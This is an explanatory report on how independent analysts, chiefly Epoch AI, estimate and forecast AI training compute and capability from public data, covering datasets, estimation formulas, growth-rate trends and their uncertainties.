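# Tracking and forecasting AI progress from public data: compute, capability and the work of independent analysts

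## What outside analysts measure, and the tools they use

A small number of researchers outside the AI companies try to work out how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. They estimate how much computing power the companies buy and how much of it goes into each new model, test what the finished models can do, and project both forward. They use public evidence, which consists of company accounts, building permits, satellite photographs, technical papers, and the models themselves. The best-known group is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases much of the field uses. METR, another nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and scenarios. University groups also do some of this work, as do individuals who publish their analyses on blogs and forums.

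Outside analysts do this work because AI companies publish little about how they make their models, and lately have published less. Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade the large developers each year on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before, and lists training data and training compute among the topics on which companies disclose least. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team made several indicators stricter and graded four companies for the first time, two of which share the lowest score, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Still, seven of the nine companies graded in both years scored lower, and six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points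 for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, describes the most capable models as the least transparent. In its data, reported parameter counts (the number of adjustable values inside a model) have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this apparent plateau is misleading because the leading companies stopped reporting them. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, kept rising over the same period.

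A government that wants to regulate models above some level of computing power needs to know how many developers the rule would cover, and an electricity planner needs to know how much power the next data centers will draw. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, writes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that by default most information about AI will stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers will learn only part of it, and late.

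### Five kinds of work

Analysts spend much of their effort collecting data on inputs, meaning chips, buildings, electricity, money and staff. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, for example, covers 99 sites. Analysts estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. Together the sites have about 20 gigawatts of power capacity, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

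Other analysts measure capability directly, because chip counts don't show what a model can do. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score.

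Analysts who track both inputs and results over time can try to separate the causes of progress. For example, in a November 2026 piece for *Data Insights*, Epoch AI's series of short analyses, Jason Li compared the capacity available for running AI agents, which had grown 4.6-fold in a year, with the raw computing power of the chips, which had grown 2.6-fold. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 leaves a gain of about 1.8-fold that came from something other than additional raw computing power. Analysts use the same division, with much less reliable numbers, to estimate how much of AI's improvement comes from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

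Analysts also project trends. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, examined bottlenecks in the chip supply and estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. That would bring the total to 100 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip.

When a question has no trend to extend, or too many, forecasters use judgement to put probabilities on outcomes and, where they can, score the results. Metaculus, a website, collects many such forecasts on dated questions. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, one individual's study of staff and capital at the AI companies, cites a Metaculus forecast that placed artificial general intelligence in July 2033. Scoring shows whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable, because events to which they give an 80% chance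 should happen about 80% of the time. A forecast for 2033 can't be scored for years, so a forecaster's record has to come from questions with nearer dates.

### Operations, logarithms and growth rates

Most of these numbers are based on the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, normally excluding experiments before the final training run. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second, and careless reports confuse it with FLOP. Training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50% of their chips' peak speed, and analysts call this share utilization.

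OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of AI, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. On an ordinary chart where Grok 4's bar was a kilometre high, AlexNet's would be a thousandth of a millimetre. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal factors. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so the two models are nine OOMs apart.

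Something that grows by a constant factor each year curves ever more steeply on an ordinary chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. This is the log-linear trend:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + g × t

Here C(t) is training compute at time t (in years), a is the starting level, and g is the slope in OOMs per year. AlexNet and Grok 4 are nine OOMs and just under thirteen years apart, which gives a slope of about 0.7. Any two points lie on a line, so this pair is not evidence of a trend. A proper fit uses many models and accounts for how widely they scatter around the line.

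The proper fit happens to give the same slope. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, has the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. "Frontier" means among the largest or most capable at release; each study draws its own line, and here it is the top five models. The dashboard expresses the rate in three ways, and readers of this literature have to move between them constantly:

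- As a factor, growth is 5× a year.
- In orders of magnitude, it is log₁₀ 5 = 0.699, or about 0.7 OOM a year.
- As a doubling time, it is the number of years T for which 5ᵀ = 2. That gives T = log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ 5 = 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 0.431 years, and 0.431 × 12 = 5.2 months.

A doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12 ÷ d), so a doubling time of 5.2 months gives a factor of about 5.

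Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate of compute is 4× to 6× a year, a range that the analysts expect to contain the true value nine times in ten. Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate become large. Over five years, 4× a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, 5× by about 3,100 and 6× by about 7,800. The interval reflects only uncertainty about past growth and doesn't account for the chance that the rate will change.

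Intervals in this field are usually multiplicative, too. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. To build an interval, analysts often use a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer draws random values for every uncertain quantity, calculates the answer and repeats this many times. They then report the range that holds the middle 90% of answers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that the ranges from which the computer draws involve some guesswork. Such intervals are useful for showing how unsure the analysts are, but nobody has measured their error rate.

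Analysts may be able to tell that company A owns more Nvidia chips than company B even if the estimated ranges for the two companies overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that both ranges are wide partly because the total number of Nvidia chips is uncertain, and a higher total would raise both companies' estimates together.

### What an extrapolation assumes

Extrapolating means extending the fitted line past the last data point, which works for as long as whatever produced the trend continues. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to companies running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. It also reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold. The match is rough because the figures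 cover different periods, but it shows that the trend depends on rising spending as well as better chips. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year at the present pace of chip improvement, spending on the largest runs must keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, or more than 500-fold over five years. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at the present pace, compute would double about every 20 months instead of every five months.

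Growth rates in this field change over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024. Capability growth, however, has sped up. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to reason this way have gained only 6 points a year. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would have forecast too little progress.

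### From one chart to shared databases

The trend that started the field came from an AI company, OpenAI. In "AI and Compute" (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If compute had doubled every 18 months, the rate often associated with Moore's law (the historical improvement in computer chips), it would have grown 12-fold over the same period.

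At first, outsiders had little of their own to compare with this result. AI Impacts reproduced it in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, noting that it had not verified the calculations. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) asked what would follow if the growth continued, and AI Impacts cites his argument that it would reach physical and financial limits within the decade. OpenAI had similarly written that cost would eventually limit the number of chips used in parallel, and that past trends were not enough to show how long this one would last.

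The 2018 analysis used data on about 15 systems to estimate a doubling time of 3.4 months. In 2021 a group of volunteers began to collect figures on hundreds of machine learning models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) presented their results for more than 120 systems and corrected the doubling time to closer to six months. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months implies growth of about 200,000-fold, while doubling every six months implies about 1,000-fold.

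After that paper's success, the volunteers founded Epoch AI, according to its *Making sense of AI*. The organisation's data hub opened with two datasets, one of which covered over 800 notable models. The models database now covers more than 3,700 systems, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the data for a general audience, and Stanford HAI drew the model statistics in this year's AI Index from a copy taken in February 2026. A growth rate that appears in all three places therefore comes from a single set of estimates.

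Heavy reliance on one institute makes its independence important. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, and paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch told only those contributors who asked where the money came from. Epoch has since called this a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to the problems reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Concern about independence applies more to private benchmarks than to counts of chips, because critics can redo much of a chip estimate from public evidence.

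### The main public datasets

Epoch AI maintains all the datasets below and lets anyone download them. *AI models* is the oldest. *AI companies* adds financial data, and *Machine learning hardware* adds chip specifications.

| Dataset | What the entries record | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | A model's developer, date, training compute, parameters and dataset size, with a grade for certainty | How fast is training compute growing? |
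| Benchmarks and ECI | A model's scores on individual benchmarks, and its combined score | How far is one model ahead of another? |
| AI Chip Sales | Estimated deliveries of a chip type in a quarter, with computing power, cost and power draw | How much new capacity does the world gain each quarter? |
| AI Chip Owners | A company's estimated stock of chips | What share do the largest cloud companies hold? |
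| AI Chip Users | The computing power available to an AI developer, in H100-equivalents | Which developer has the most to work with? |
| Data centers | A site's location, power, computing capacity, cost and building schedule | When will the next very large site open? |
| AI companies | Reported revenue, funding, staff, users and compute spending | Is revenue keeping up with spending? |
| Machine learning hardware | A chip's specifications, from its datasheet | How much faster is each new generation of chips? |

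Analysts need separate datasets for who owns chips and who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they run. Epoch AI credits those chips to the cloud companies that own them, such as Microsoft and Amazon, so a ranking by ownership would badly understate the computing power of two leading developers. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running, since installation in a data center can come weeks or months after delivery.

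## The database of AI models and the growth of training compute

Epoch AI estimated the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by fitting a line through entries in its AI models database. The line's slope depends partly on how analysts fill in the entries, but more on which entries they choose to plot.

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, uses Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as its worked example. Meta reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Assuming 40% utilization, the analysts estimated the training compute at 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. They also estimated it from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word), and got 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI plots 8.1 × 10²³, halfway between the two estimates. The entry's notes include the arithmetic so that readers can check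 it.

Most entries in Epoch AI's database are incomplete. Of the 3,731 models listed, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute. The database gives parameter counts for 64% of all listed models, training times for 15%, and the standard measure of utilization for only 63 models.

### Which models get in

The database has loose entry rules. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, reliable documents must show that a model exists, the model must learn from data, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. The database excludes a historically important thesis on the theory behind such machines because the work did not involve training a model.

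Most published trends use a smaller set of 1,128 "notable" models. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best existing model at a task of real interest, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
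- It has comparable historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it as notable as models that meet the other conditions.

These rules have changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost rule. The cost rule is a problem for anyone studying compute because it selects models partly by the quantity under study. Any sufficiently expensive model qualifies without having to meet another criterion. Because expensive models have become more common in recent years, the rule probably makes the fitted line a little steeper.

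Epoch AI's database covers some periods and fields better than others. In June 2026 it had only 215 models from before 2010, drawn mostly from textbooks and reviews, compared with 3,306 from 2010 onward. Its coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. Staff add the most prominent releases within days, but obscure ones can take months.

### Estimating compute from chips and time

When a developer publishes its training compute, analysts copy the figure. Otherwise they usually have two ways to estimate it. The simpler one uses hardware:

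training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this to ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The V100's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a day has 86,400 seconds, and the analysts assumed 30% utilization:

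2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the first of these numbers. The peak speed comes from Nvidia's datasheet, but it applies only if OpenAI stored numbers in a 16-bit format, which chips process faster than the older 32-bit one. OpenAI didn't say which it used, and the analysts assumed 16 bits because a large company training a big model in 2020 had good reason to use the faster format.

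Guessing the wrong number format can distort a compute estimate more than guessing the wrong utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives average peak speeds for the chips that researchers used each year, as a fallback for papers that don't name their hardware. For 2021, the average is 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits and nearly six times as high, 3.7 × 10¹⁴, at 16 bits. Utilization varies less among large language models. The same guide cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. But when the volunteers who later founded Epoch AI built the first version of the dataset, they often assumed 10% utilization. Any old entry that still relied on that assumption would be three to five times too low by the present standard of 30 to 50%.

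### Estimating compute from the model and its data

Analysts prefer to count operations when they know enough about the model, because the count doesn't require a guess about utilization. For most language models the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. If a developer trains on the same text twice, D is twice the size of the dataset.

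The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs with each parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find out how to improve it, calculating two sets of results at each layer. One shows how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. The other shows how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. Each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four, for a total of six.

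The rule is approximate. The first layer of a network has no preceding layer, so its backward pass takes about half as much computation as usual. A more serious problem is that the rule assumes the computer uses each parameter once per token. Networks for image recognition apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so they perform many more operations per parameter. The table that turns words into numbers has many parameters but requires almost no arithmetic, because the computer only looks up a row. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting the connections in a network where possible.

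Mixture-of-experts models need another adjustment. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so N should include only the parameters active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active, and Epoch AI records its training compute as 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 235 billion would give about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eleven times as much, and would put the model level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023.

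Sources also count operations differently. Chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction. Some papers count this as one operation, but chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two, so analysts have to double some published figures. They don't adjust for number format, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

### Checking the Transformer example

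*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a translation system. Six encoder layers read the source sentence and six decoder layers write the translation. The larger of the paper's two main versions has 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps, each on a batch of about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Source tokens pass only through the encoder and target tokens only through the decoder, so one source token and one target token together make one pass through the whole network. Counting each such pair once, D is 25,000 × 300,000, or 7.5 × 10⁹.

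The factor-6 rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI instead counts the operations layer by layer and gets 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The two methods should agree closely for a network like this, so a gap of nearly 40% is suspicious.

The cause is a slip in the attention layers, where the network compares each word with the others. Each of these layers has 16 parallel units, called heads. The worked example gives each head an input 64 numbers wide. In the design that Vaswani and colleagues describe, each head receives the full 1,024 numbers that represent a word and reduces them to 64, so 64 is the width of what comes out. With the correct width, the cost of an attention layer per token is:

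2 × 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) = 8.5 × 10⁶ FLOP

The 20 is the average sentence length in tokens, and the 192 and 128 are sums of the 64-number widths inside a head. With the correction applied, the total is close to the factor-6 result.

| Part of the network | Number of layers | FLOP per token per layer, as published | FLOP per token per layer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 18 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁶ |
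| Fully connected | 12 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Final output | 1 | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| **One forward pass, whole network** | | **3.1 × 10⁸** | **4.2 × 10⁸** |
| **Training compute (× 3 × 7.5 × 10⁹)** | | **6.97 × 10¹⁸** | **9.3 × 10¹⁸** |

The slip was easy to miss because Epoch AI's parameter count, which used the wrong width, came to 210 million, close to the reported 213 million. The wrong width leaves out about 53 million parameters in the attention layers, but a second mistake almost exactly offset this. Epoch AI counted three separate tables for converting between words and numbers, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table, and this added about 54 million parameters that don't exist.

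Vaswani and colleagues made their own estimate from hardware, multiplying eight Nvidia P100 chips by 3.5 days and by 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, with no further discount for utilization, to get 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the same calculation gives 9.2 × 10¹⁸, in line with the corrected count. Epoch AI plots 7.4 × 10¹⁸, about a fifth lower. An error of that size has no visible effect on a trend spanning many orders of magnitude. When Epoch AI compared the two methods on several models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

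### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of its model, analysts can estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute generally score higher. Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute and scores are both known, such as Meta's Llama 3, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the other model's score on each curve and reads off the compute that would normally produce it. It combines the estimates from many benchmarks with any information it has about the developer's chips. To test the curves, it holds back some of the known results and checks that the fitted values remain reasonable.

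The method overestimates a model's training compute if the developer has found better training methods or cleaner data, because the model then scores like one trained with more compute. For leading models of 2024, the analysts tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Compute figures obtained this way are useless for studying how compute affects scores, because the analysts inferred them by assuming that the relationship holds. Including them would make the relationship look tighter than it is. If excellent methods let a model reach its score with a tenth of the usual compute, its inferred figure would be about ten times too high. The model would then fall on the curve, when its true figure would have made it an outlier that might have shown the effect of better methods. The database has a field for the estimation method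 so that users can filter these entries out.

### How wrong an entry may be

Each entry has one of three confidence grades. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% intervals, replacing looser verbal definitions:

| Grade | True value should lie within | Typical case | Equivalent in time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | Known hardware and duration, assumed utilization | 8 months |
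| Likely | 10× either way | One important detail missing | 17 months |
| Speculative | About 31× either way | Hardware and duration both guessed from a plausible range | 2 years and 2 months |

The last column converts each error into the time that training compute takes to grow by that factor. The factor of 31 is one and a half orders of magnitude. MedBERT, a medical language model, is a borderline case. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, so Epoch AI puts the uncertainty in its training compute at a factor of four. GPT-4's grade is Speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

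The grade applies to the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with a well-known parameter count can still have a poor grade. The grades are the analysts' own judgements, and nobody has compared a large sample of entries with the developers' internal figures to see whether nine in ten fall within the stated range.

Random errors in compute estimates have little effect on a trend, because estimates that are too high offset those that are too low. A bias that grows over time is more serious. Suppose that analysts' estimates were accurate at the start of a period and drifted steadily until they were a third of the true values at the end. Over 15 years, this would make growth of 4.7× a year look like 4.4×, which is a small difference. Over the shorter period since 2020, it would make 6× a year look like 5×. Such a drift is possible because figures for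 many recent frontier models are missing. Epoch AI assumes that the estimates are unbiased when it fits its trend for notable models.

### The three eras

Epoch AI's "three eras" paper of 2022, by Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues, was the first large analysis of these entries. It divided 70 years of machine learning into three trends.

| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
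|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale | Late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, which suggests that researchers were spending roughly the same on each model and getting more compute for the money. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, then gave them a reason to spend more. The third trend begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sevilla and colleagues argued that large companies had started training models with about a hundred times more compute than other models of the same date.

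The paper also explains why OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to roughly OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got 3.7 months from 31 models. OpenAI's rate was therefore a fair description of those five years, but OpenAI had only those years to study. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, also looked at a short period, but he compared the largest models of 2017 and 2020 and concluded that growth had stalled.

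The large-scale trend was the weakest part of the analysis. The group first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then reproduced their choice with a statistical threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of a similar date, on a logarithmic scale. Lower thresholds changed the doubling time only slightly, to between 10 and 12 months. The group acknowledged that, with 16 models, the slower growth could be noise. They also suggested real causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of running thousands of chips together.

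Later models show that the slower rate didn't last. GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If training compute had doubled every 9.9 months from then on, it would have reached about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used roughly 22 times as much.

### How the choice of models sets the trend

By 2024 the analysts had more than three times as many compute estimates, and they dropped the large-scale category. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. This definition is simpler than the old one and less sensitive to outliers. It also gives faster growth, 5.3× a year instead of 3.7×, on the same data from 2010 to May 2024.

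The analysis includes growth rates for several other groups. The last row of the table shows the more recent trend on Epoch AI's dashboard, which uses the top five.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Top 10, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Top 10, all fields | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
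| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) |
| Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5× (4 to 6) |

The rate for notable language models is more than twice the rate for all notable models, and both are correct for the models they describe. Language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest game-playing and vision systems, and they grew very quickly until they caught up around 2020. After that they could grow only as fast as the frontier, so extrapolating the 9.5× rate from 2020 would have overestimated their growth.

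The estimated growth rate of frontier training compute depends little on how many models are included in the frontier group. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the rate since 2010 stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. Estimates from very small groups are less reliable. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models appears to have grown 10.9× a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and its interval runs from 4× to 63×.

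The most widely quoted growth rate for the training compute of notable models is 4.4× a year since 2010, which means doubling every 5.6 months. Epoch AI gives it as the headline of an analysis of 428 models, the latest of them from September 2025. The regression results below the headline give 4.7×, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Presumably somebody updated one figure and not the other. The headline rate is within the interval, and the difference matters little over a year or two, but it compounds to nearly a factor of three over 15 years.

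Publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute among these models. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, from June 2025, used 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Grok 4, released a month later, used about 50,000 times as much. The 4.4× rate therefore describes growth in the middle of a very wide range, and is a poor guide to how much training compute any particular new model will use.

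The true uncertainty is probably also greater than the interval implies, because the 428 points aren't independent. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train a base model in the total for any model derived from it. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, then built Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM from it with little extra compute. The sample includes all four, with totals between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it counts one very large training run four times.

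A few unusual systems can also change the frontier trend. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program, spent most of their compute playing simulated games to generate training data. Epoch AI excluded both when it calculated the 4.2× rate since 2018. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3×, because they raise the trend's starting point.

The analysts seem to have since revised their estimates of how much compute these systems used. In Lyzhov's comparison, which Epoch AI reported in 2022, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In the 428-model sample, Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times lower, probably because the newer figure leaves out the compute used for simulated games. On the newer figures, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas OpenAI's 2018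 analysis found 300,000-fold growth. Confidence grades don't cover this kind of difference, because it comes from how training is defined and not from missing information.

### Testing the trend on later models

Epoch AI tested its growth rates of 4× to 5× a year by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3. At those rates, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Gemini Ultra followed that December. GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10²⁵, both within the projected ranges.

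This test is easier than it looks, because the analysts had fitted the rates to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models from before GPT-3, they found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for the frontier. Extrapolating those rates to March 2023 gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is inside that range as well, but the range spans almost a factor of nine after less than three years, so a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted GPT-4's general scale but not much more.

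Grok 4, released in July 2025, provides a later test of the growth rate. If training compute had grown 4× a year from GPT-3, it would have reached 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then; at 5× a year, it would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁷. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.2× a year between the two models. It is still the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. The top-five trend is a little steeper, partly because a line through many models can rise faster than the path between two record-holders, especially when the first was well ahead of its rivals, as GPT-3 was.

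### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted separate log-linear trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of the chips to find out how much each contributes to the growth of training compute. The analysis used top-10 models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% |
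| Longer training runs | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The logarithm of 1.69 is about 41% of that sum, so additional chips account for about 41% of the growth.

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, while the measured growth in training compute for the same group is 4.2×. Most of the gap arises because developers disclose different details about different models, so each line in the table is based on a different set of models. When the analysts used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, which was not significantly different from the direct measurement. Utilization may also have contributed a little. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data, which would account for about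 7% of the growth, but the analysts left it out because they considered the sample too small.

The ranking of these causes is less certain than the causes themselves, because the ranges for chip numbers and run length overlap and the result depends on the sample. Among the top five models, additional chips account for 48% of the growth instead of about 40%. If the analysis starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×. Longer runs account for a substantial part of the growth in any case. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also attributes about a third of growth since 2020 to them, though runs much longer than a year appear unlikely.

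## Estimating a training run that its developer keeps secret

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, three flagship models it released between February 2025 and September 2026. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of all three. A year before GPT-6 appeared, Epoch also forecast how the new model's training compute would compare with the other two's.

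### GPT-4.5: chips and dates

Epoch AI studied GPT-4.5's training run while working out how OpenAI spent its computing budget in 2024. The analysts had better evidence about the chips and the dates than about the model, so they put a range on each, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

The analysts estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. They assume that OpenAI trained the model at Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, whose size they judged from satellite images and another group's estimate. They estimate that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, because training probably began in May and ended in September. A run between those months would last 93 to 152 days, depending on the exact dates.

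An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the low ends together at 30% utilization, and the high ends at 50%, gives:

Low: 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

High: 100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 = 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The result is roughly 1 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is wider than it needs to be, because the low figure assumes a small cluster, a short run and poor utilization all at once. If the three quantities vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median near 2.6 × 10²⁶. That calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that OpenAI used a different site, or only part of this one.

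Epoch AI has also published a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below even the low end of the hardware calculation. The figure appears in its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute the analysts inferred from benchmark scores. When they tested that method on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range of errors reached a factor of five. For example, the method estimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

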